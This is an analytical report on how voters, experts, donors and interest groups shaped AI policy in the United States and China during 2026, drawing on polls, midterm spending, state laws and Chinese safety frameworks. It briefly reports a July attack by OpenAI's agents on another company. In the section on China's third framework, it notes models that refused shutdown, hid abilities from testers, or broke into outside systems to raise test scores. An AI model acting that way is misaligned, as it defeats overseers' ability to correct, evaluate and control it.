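Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI, but few name it as the country's top problem, which weakens the pressure on politicians to act. Every month Gallup phones about 1,000 adults and asks them to name the most important problem facing the country. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, while 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living.

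The figure was also 1% in April and August, and below 0.5% in the other six months since January. In a sample of 1,000, one more mention can move the figure from below 0.5% to 1%, so these small changes mean nothing. But the series rules out a large jump in salience after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July.

Gallup's categories may miss some concern about AI. Someone who expects AI to take her job might say "unemployment", and someone whose electricity bill has risen because of a nearby data centre might say "cost of living". But unemployment also got only 1% in September, so even if everyone who named it was thinking of AI, the total would be about 2%.

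A few more people name AI when they can choose more than one issue. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, including 25% who did not rank AI in their top two. The remaining 2% make up about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely (2 ÷ 27). Among everyone else, about 5% ranked AI in their top two (4 ÷ 73).

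Voters who expect AI to kill everyone therefore rank it hardly any higher than other voters do. This doesn't mean they don't care, because some may have ranked it third. But if they firmly believed that AI would end humanity, many more of them would surely have put it in their top two.

### Why 77% call regulation urgent and 1% name AI

In a poll reported by Fox News (2026), 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. The pollsters interviewed 1,002 people, drawn at random from a national voter file, on 15–18 May. Respondents didn't have to choose between issues, so one person could call AI, fuel prices and hospitals all very urgent, whereas most people name only one problem in answer to Gallup's open question.

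The gap between the two kinds of question is large for almost every subject. Between 28 September and 4 October, Pew Research Center asked 5,062 adults how concerned they were about a list of economic matters (*Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative*, 2026). The table compares Pew's results with Gallup's for September.

| Subject | Very concerned (Pew) | Name it as the most important problem (Gallup) |
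|---|---|---|
| Fuel and energy prices | 74% | 4% |
| Prices of food and consumer goods (Gallup: cost of living) | 73% | 13% |
| Cost of healthcare (Gallup: healthcare) | 69% | 3% |
| AI's role in the economy (Gallup: computers and technology) | 50% | 1% |
| People unable to find jobs (Gallup: unemployment) | 48% | 1% |

The categories don't match exactly, but healthcare, like AI, worries half the country, though almost nobody names either first. Only 3% name healthcare in Gallup's question, yet Congress regularly legislates on it. AI's score of 1% therefore doesn't prove that politicians will ignore it.

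AI probably ranks low partly because people seldom run into its worst dangers. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) quotes the opinion researcher Karlyn Bowman, who says that everyone feels price rises while the national debt is too abstract to enter people's daily lives. The risk of human extinction from AI is even more abstract than the debt.

Congressional staff seem to know that AI is a low priority for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staffers, found that 6% thought AI or data centres would be among the three most important issues to voters in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation. A legislator with these advisers would have had little reason to spend the year on an AI bill, even if four in five constituents supported it.

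### What research on responsiveness predicts

Responsiveness is the degree to which government policy moves with public opinion. The best-known American study of it is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, and scored whether powerful interest groups were mostly for or against. They then fitted this equation:

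chance of adoption = *a* + *b*₁ × middle-income support + *b*₂ × affluent support + *b*₃ × interest-group support

With each kind of support on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates were *b*₁ = 0.03 for middle-income people, *b*₂ = 0.76 for affluent people and *b*₃ = 0.56 for interest groups. Once the equation allows for what affluent people and interest groups want, the opinion of middle-income people makes almost no difference.

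Critics reply that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) reexamined the data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that middle-income people would get most of what they want even if politicians listened only to the rich. Gilens calls this "democracy by coincidence" and thinks it fails people whenever the rich want something else.

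The data also show that any policy change is hard to pass. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) puts more weight on salience. He studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that business usually prevails on technical subjects that voters don't follow. Managers know more than legislators, lobby when nobody else is watching, and often write the rules themselves through informal committees. When a subject becomes salient, politicians have to worry about voters, and expertise and lobbying have much less influence.

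The two theories make different predictions about AI. Gilens and Page's account implies that the preferences of affluent Americans and organised interests will matter far more than those of a national majority. There is no obvious reason to expect affluent Americans to oppose AI rules, so interest groups should decide most disputes, and the status quo should usually survive where those groups are divided. Culpepper's argument implies that the outcome will vary by subject, with companies doing well on the testing of advanced models, which few voters follow, and badly on any part of AI that voters talk about. In 2026 that part was data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI.

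### Data centres and the midterms

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll for the elections of 3 November, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. 76% would oppose one in their community. The poll asked about data centres directly, so these answers probably exaggerate how many votes the issue changed. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 40% of voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 30% named the state of democracy, which leaves about 30% for everything else.

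Politicians did change their promises about data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, after opposition had grown, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The industry still wanted them and no expert body had advised against them, so public opinion is by far the most likely cause. This is the clearest case in 2026 of voters changing a politician's position on AI, although the policy changed less than he had promised. Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who went on to beat him, called the halt a pause "in name only".

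Voters also directly approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballots, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The survey researchers who wrote the article had polled 1,000 adults in August. Asked why they opposed data centres, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A vote against a data centre is therefore usually about water, noise or electricity. It may slow AI development a little, but it does not make companies test their models.

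The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest the issue helped Democrats win. But Donald Trump championed data centres, so some people may have turned against him and data centres at the same time, and a one-time survey can't show which opinion came first. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, in which people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. A better test would compare the swing in districts with a planned data centre to the swing in similar districts without one.

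Before the election, neither party had much to gain from AI in general. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 27 February to 3 March, 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would, according to The Washington Times (2026). Another 33% thought both parties were inadequate. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The November results gave Democrats a reason to make AI a Democratic issue.

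### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of political committees together spent at least $117 million on the midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. The amounts and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
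| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected (two of Leading the Future's races not yet called) | 41 | 10 |
| Spending per candidate backed | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A donor who supports an almost certain winner may gain access to her, but can't take credit for her election.

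The contest over Bores is more informative, because the two networks fought each other directly. Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for the House in June. His defeat doesn't prove that the industry can punish its critics, because he may well have lost without either network's involvement. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, notes that he was far from the front of the field when Leading the Future first attacked him. Public First also spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him.

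OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the race that Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million that year, backed out of giving another $25 million. Researchers and engineers at AI companies therefore have some political influence apart from polls and testimony, because their employers need them.

Both networks mostly avoided contested general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future says money does more in primaries, where voters often don't know the candidates. The Intercept says the industry pulled back when it saw how unpopular data centres and AI had become.

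Both explanations fit Culpepper's argument, because a primary gets less attention than a general election. The industry's advertising also fits it. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for a Texas Republican, didn't mention AI, only "promoting American technology investment", according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

An allied committee did enter one prominent general election, but its candidate lost. Building the Future, which is closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million through two campaign arms to support Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). NDTV Profit puts the sum at just over $4.1 million. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Republicans were losing all over the country, so AI may not have been the reason for Graham's defeat.

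Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

### State laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed another a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator who won a seat in Congress this November, wrote both. The first would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if their models caused serious harm. Most large AI companies opposed it. The second, SB 53, requires big developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns.

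Public opinion can't explain why Newsom treated the two bills differently, because concern in Pew's surveys hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. The bill's content did change. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended more transparency and incident reporting, and SB 53 largely follows those recommendations. Anthropic also endorsed the bill. This is fairly good evidence that experts and companies shaped the law, but it doesn't show how much influence each had, because the experts recommended measures that some companies could accept.

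New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed Bores's bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after securing changes that brought it close to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Public opinion may have helped the bill pass the legislature, but the later changes moved it toward what the industry wanted.

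Deaths had a more visible effect on another Californian law. In 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, and his mother campaigned for legislation. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. The deaths probably put the subject on the agenda, but on the same day Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

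Organised professionals were important in Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional. The state's chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law. The chapter's members had reason to worry about patients and about losing work to chatbots, so the law is a case of experts and an interest group wanting the same thing.

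### The fight over overriding state laws

The AI industry suffered its largest defeat in Congress on an issue that few voters followed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Many technology companies wanted a single national standard instead of fifty state ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

If state officials count as an interest group, Gilens and Page's emphasis on such groups explains the result better than a simple reading of Culpepper, which implies that the companies should have won because the subject was technical and obscure. Public opinion wasn't much of an obstacle to the companies, since fewer than half of Americans opposed blocking state AI laws when YouGov asked nearly a year later. But other groups lobbied too. State attorneys general and Republican governors objected to losing their powers,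 children's charities wanted to keep protections against harmful chatbots, and musicians wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices.

The obstacles to passing any federal law also made it harder for the industry to override state AI laws, which requires a new federal law. Another attempt to pass one failed in late 2025. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal them. Whether federal law should override state AI laws was still the main dispute between the two sides' political committees after the midterms, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

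The same obstacles now protect the industry from strict federal rules. A spokesman for Leading the Future told reporters that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and a bill also needs Trump's signature unless two-thirds of both chambers override him. So a Democratic-controlled Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, but it needs Republican votes to regulate AI companies.

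### A pause bill and a voluntary accord

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest federal measure of 2026 about a week before the Anthropic researcher publicly resigned in September. Their bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules, and would permanently ban AI that can surpass human intelligence and resist being shut down.

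The resignation can't have prompted the proposal, which came first. The July attack by OpenAI's agents could have, but so could the campaign against data centres or the two men's long-standing dislike of large technology companies. No strong evidence supports any of these explanations. The bill has not become law.

In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. Support for a halt was lower in the September polls, at 30% in Quinnipiac's and 48% in the one by Public First, the British research firm (not the campaign network of the same name).

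Support for a pause depends heavily on how the poll describes it and what alternatives it offers. The Data for Progress question linked the pause to safety rules and a new regulator, which makes it sound temporary and sensible. Opponents of the bill would describe the pause as giving China the lead, and nobody knows how much support would remain after such a campaign.

The federal government's most prominent step of the autumn was an accord rather than legislation, signed on 29 September by Trump and the heads of six technology companies. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press (2026) described the accord as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The government has no legal means of enforcing it.

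The accord is close to what Culpepper's argument predicts for a subject voters don't rank highly, since the companies agreed to informal rules they will largely apply themselves. There would probably have been less pressure to sign without the July attack and the warnings from inside the industry in September. The election was also five weeks away, and two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. The timing fits all of these causes, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

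### Do polls overstate support for costly rules?

Sceptics of AI polling argue that respondents support regulation because they give up nothing by doing so, and that the majority would shrink in a real campaign. Some questions make regulation even easier to support. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation, but respondents were choosing between a reassuring option and no rules at all. In Fox's poll, 80% would put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, but few people will say they are against the public interest.

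Gun control shows how much polls and votes can differ. National polls have long found that more than 80% of Americans want background checks for gun buyers. In 2016, only about 48% of Maine voters supported extending such checks, and a similar measure in Nevada passed with just over 50%. By then, voters had heard from opponents and were deciding on a particular law instead of a general idea.

If support for AI regulation fell by as much, the 86% support Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards would drop to about 50%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because no group of AI users is as organised or as attached to its rights as gun owners are, although the AI industry has more money than the gun lobby.

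The data centre votes are some evidence against the sceptics. Polls in 2026 found that 65% to 76% of people would oppose a data centre in their community, and limits on them passed almost everywhere they were put to a vote. Some voters seem to have been willing to give up local tax revenue. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), earlier polling had found that more people thought data centres good for that revenue than bad for it. But the places that hold such votes tend to have residents who are already angry. Blocking a nearby building also brings local people a definite benefit, while slowing AI development would spread both benefits and drawbacks over the whole country.

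Polls are probably right that most Americans want more AI regulation, but unreliable on how much they would give up for it. A useful survey would describe a drawback of the rule, such as slower medical research or a more expensive chatbot, show respondents the best arguments from both sides, and then ask them again.

### What an accident could change

Salience can rise much faster than concern. Just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, almost nobody named terrorism when Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem. The month after, 46% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Forty-five days after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. By August 2026 fewer than 1% named terrorism, although much of what the government built in response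 still exists.

Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, expects something similar for AI. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little idea of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right in 2022. If he is right, today's 1% is a poor predictor of the politics of AI after a disaster.

The events of 2026 suggest that the accident would have to hurt people. The July attack by OpenAI's agents was close to what safety researchers had warned about for years, but nobody died, and the importance the public gave to AI as an issue barely changed. One teenager's death had more effect on Californian law, perhaps because parents could imagine it happening to their own child.

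An accident also might not lead to the rules that safety researchers want. Congress would be in a hurry and would probably start from existing bills. One might impose a pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose. Another might set a modest national standard that overrides stricter state laws, which would give Leading the Future much of what it has campaigned for.

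## How expert and public concern reach policy in China

Chinese scientists have helped get warnings about AI escaping human control into official documents, but most of the AI rules China enforces deal with online content, personal data and the treatment of consumers. Public anger has probably contributed to some of those rules, usually when it was directed at a company and the government had its own reasons to act.

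### From a scientist's advice to a rule

Academics are one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Xue Lan, a policy professor at Tsinghua University, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including one that AI should remain under human control at all times.

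The Communist Party's leadership sets the broad goals. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting that lays out economic and social plans for five years, called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Its decision listed this goal alongside public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but didn't name the risks the system should address.

The details come from China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and the standards committee TC260. In the first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, they wrote that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A year later they added a possible sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do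 About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the 2025 version as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks.

The frameworks only make recommendations, but regulators have begun to turn them into more specific rules. In May 2026 the regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Many experts can take part in this work. Also in May, over 350 representatives of more than 200 organisations met with TC260's AI safety group to discuss 16 proposed standards, according to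 Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

Experts also take language from the leadership. After the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. President Xi Jinping used almost the same list in a speech in July 2026, and TC260 copied his wording into its next framework that September. So shared wording doesn't show who persuaded whom. Even the 2021 call for human control may not have started with experts, because Xi had said in 2018 that AI should be "controllable".

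### How scientists got an AI safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best-documented case of expert influence. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

It grew out of the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The people who later did most to build it were Xue; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. In 2019 Fu led the drafting of principles under which AI should be safe and controllable.

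International contacts gave these experts more standing at home. In May 2023 Zeng and other Chinese academics signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. China attended the Bletchley summit that November, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Some of China's leading AI experts then wanted China to have its own institute.

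Several Chinese speakers supported the idea of a national AI safety institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024. After the Third Plenum a month later, groups in Beijing and Shanghai seem to have competed to become that institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. The association launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. By then other countries had formed a network of institutes without China, and the association was China's way to gain a place among them, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

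The founders included most of the rivals rather than choosing between them. According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), they include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. One of those two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry.

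The association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. It has no known power to make a company submit a model or delay a release. In October 2025 it still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the Carnegie researchers. An official from the economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backs it.

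Its influence on companies also looks weak. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments modelled on an international pledge made in Seoul. Companies renewed the commitments under the association's name in July 2025, but DeepSeek wasn't among them. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had kept it, although compliance elsewhere was also inconsistent.

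Experts clearly helped to create the association, but it required little of the government, which had other reasons to want it. Singer and colleagues think the Party backed it largely to take part in international discussions. Its name suits both foreign and Chinese audiences, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. If the association gained the power to test models before their release, that would be much stronger evidence of influence, because the government would be accepting a burden on its own companies.

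### How seriously China's leaders take severe risks

Senior Chinese figures have warned for several years about losing control of AI. Examples appear in work by Singer and colleagues and in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

| Speaker | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jun, ambassador to the United Nations | July 2023 | AI must not turn into "a runaway wild horse" |
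| Zeng Yi, scientist | July 2023 | There is a risk that AI will cause human extinction |
| Andrew Yao, scientist | July 2024 | "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" |
| Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | January 2025 | Reckless competition between countries will lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore |
| Xi Jinping, president | July 2026 | China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |

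The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has a reason to pick quotations that make China look willing to cooperate. The quotations are well sourced, but MIRI leaves out a sentence that came straight after Xi's call for human control. In it, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", as quoted in the Oman Observer. He was probably criticising American restrictions on technology exports. In its summary of the speech, China's State Council (2026) lists openness and innovation first and awareness of risk second.

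The scientists are also blunter than the politicians. None of the three officials in the table mentioned extinction. MIRI says that Yao, Zeng and Xue have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but its only quotation from Xue is a complaint that international agreements are fragmented. A 2024 article he co-wrote in the journal *Science* is better evidence for his view, because it warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems.

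TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, says that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement and that people need to watch whether they can still foresee and control where it is going. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. The last case closely matches the July attack by OpenAI's agents, so the experts probably responded to it within two months. But the framework also makes innovation and development the "first priority".

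The government's "AI Plus" plan aims for more than 90% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2030, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. When American executives called for slower development this September, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the call as a "coordinated play" to keep the United States ahead, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

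The warnings may still be sincere. A leader who fears losing control of AI could also distrust a slowdown proposed by the companies that are ahead. But how much growth the government gives up for safety would be better evidence of its concern than speeches are. It does sometimes slow its companies down. According to Mint, the Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan has noted that testing requirements delayed some Chinese models and pushed some companies out of generative AI. But the tests required under the 2023 rules on generative AI are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output. It would be stronger evidence of concern about losing control of AI if a regulator held back a model for that reason.

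### How officials respond without elections

Chinese officials don't face competitive elections, but they do respond to some pressure from citizens. The best evidence is an experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016). They found online forums on the websites of 2,227 of China's 2,869 counties and managed to post a message on 2,103 of them. In each message, a fictitious man said he had lost his job, had a sick mother and a son at school, and wanted help getting welfare payments.

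A quarter of the counties, chosen at random, received only this request. The others received the same request with one extra passage:

- The man said that people around him had the same problem, and that they would work out what to do together if the county couldn't help.
- He said he would have to report the problem to higher officials.
- He said he was a long-standing and loyal Party member.

Chen and colleagues then checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

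| Message | Counties | Reply rate | Difference from the plain request, in points | Replies that anyone could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 519 | 32% | – | 21% |
| Threat to act together | 525 | 42% | +10 (4 to 16) | About 31% |
| Threat to tell higher officials | 531 | 40% | +8 (2 to 14) | About 26% |
| Loyal Party member | 528 | 36% | +4 (−2 to 10) | About 25% |

Both threats made officials more likely to reply, but the experiment doesn't show which works better. Party loyalty may have had no effect, though a rise of nearly 10 points is also compatible with the data. Only the threat to act together clearly increased the number of public replies. Officials may have wanted other people with the same problem to see that the county was dealing with it.

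Chen and colleagues measured whether county officials answered messages with information about an existing benefit, which is much easier than changing a policy. County governments also don't write national AI rules. The researchers mention a 2014 study by Rory Truex, which found that proposals by members of China's national legislature tend to match citizens' preferences. Proposals are closer to policy, but they may match simply because the members share the public's views.

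If national officials have similar motives, they are likely to respond most to AI problems that could lead people to act together or embarrass the government. Delivery riders who lose pay because of an algorithm know each other and can refuse to work. People who worry that AI will escape control in ten years have no obvious place to gather and no local official to blame.

### Rules that followed public anger

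Several Chinese AI rules did follow public anger, but in each case the government also had another motive.

**Deepfakes.** In 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became hugely popular within days, and users objected that its terms gave the company broad rights over pictures of their faces. That November, regulators issued rules requiring labels on fake audio and video, and wider rules on synthetic media took effect in 2023. The rules dealt mostly with deception and false news rather than privacy, which had been the main complaint, so the outcry probably affected their timing more than their content. Singer and colleagues attribute the government's early interest in deepfakes to its wish to control information.

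**Delivery algorithms** are the strongest case of public concern influencing policy. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps kept shortening deadlines until riders had to run red lights to be on time. The article spread across the country. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require platforms to protect workers' rights when algorithms set their pay, hours and orders. The rules are mainly about online content, so they probably wouldn't have covered this without the outcry. The government was also reining in its largest technology companies at the time, which made it easier to act. But the rules didn't solve the problem. Regulators began another campaign in late 2024 against algorithms that harm gig workers or charge some customers more, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of China's AI rules in 2025.

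**Facial recognition.** In 2019, a law professor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park for requiring visitors to scan their faces. In March 2021, state television showed shops secretly scanning customers' faces, and that July the Supreme People's Court restricted the use of facial recognition by businesses and property managers. The quick response suggests that the publicity mattered, but state television chose to air the story. The restrictions largely did not apply to police surveillance, although the students surveyed at Peking and Tsinghua universities most often ranked surveillance as AI's worst risk.

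**Humanlike AI.** Rules in force since 15 July 2026 cover chatbots that act as friends or partners. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) summarises the December 2025 draft. Under that draft, companies would have to step in when users show extreme distress or addiction, remind them to take a break after two hours, and uphold "core socialist values". Children could use emotional companions only with a guardian's consent. China has since banned AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Parents may have asked for stricter rules. Regulators may also have been worried about vulgar content, over which Shanghai's regulator had summoned the makers of one companion app in June 2025, or have acted because Chinese officials had seen American teenagers' deaths lead to lawsuits and new laws. I don't know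 of evidence that separates these causes.

Looking only at existing rules makes the public seem more influential than it is, because it leaves out complaints that led to no rule. In July 2024, for example, taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that driverless cars were taking their work. Their complaints spread widely online, but the driverless service kept growing. A fairer test would list public outcries about AI, including those that censors removed, and count how many led to a rule within two years.

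Official attention can also create public concern. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the cybersecurity emergency team warned about its flaws, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on its dangers. The manual's title drew over a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If strict rules on agents follow, it would be wrong to attribute them to public demand.

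### What China counts as AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in AI policy it also covers control of political content. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates the word as "Safety/Security" in a recent Chinese report. A translation that uses only "safety" can make a document about censorship look like one about AI escaping control.

In its guide to emergencies in generative AI, the committee TC260 counts output that seriously violates socialist core values as a safety incident, in the same class as a large data leak. According to Mondaq, a company must report such incidents immediately if they happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might harm society. By this report's definition of AI safety, a chatbot criticising the Party is not a safety failure. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes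 further and argues that important parts of the official approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

But some of what China calls *anquan* is AI safety in the usual sense. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The framework is therefore only partly about AI safety, and either counting it or leaving it out would be partly right.

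The third framework shows how much the definition affects a count. TC260 lists 17 risks that come from the technology itself:

| What is counted | Risks |
|---|---|
| Everything listed under *anquan* | 17 |
| Unreliable or harmful behaviour, including bias, attacks on models and poor explainability | About 8 |
| Models that seize permissions, deceive testers or refuse instructions | 1 |

The rest include copyright and privacy problems in training data, and foreign governments cutting off China's supply of chips. These numbers show that a count of Chinese "AI safety" activity could be many times too high. They don't measure priorities, because a single item can matter more than several others.

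Enforcement figures have the same problem. By June 2025, internet platforms supervised by Shanghai's regulator had blocked or removed more than 820,000 items in a campaign against the misuse of AI, and had taken down over 2,700 AI agents. The campaign targeted problems such as cloned faces and voices and unregistered products, so these totals don't show a huge safety effort. Nationwide, most penalties involving AI concern content or failure to register a service.

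Searching for *anquan* also misses relevant work. A Chinese paper on getting AI to follow human intentions may use the words for "alignment" or "controllable" instead. A researcher could deal with both problems by searching for all of these terms and reading a random sample of the results. If a search finds 1,000 documents, and 20 of a random sample of 100 are about AI safety in the sense used here, the estimate is 200, with a 95% margin of error of about 80.

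Some documents would be hard to classify even after reading them. This October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of very large models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The Commerce Ministry said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Limiting the spread of powerful models could reduce misuse, but the proposal also restricts solar and biomedical technologies in which China is competitive, so protecting Chinese industry is probably at least part of the reason.

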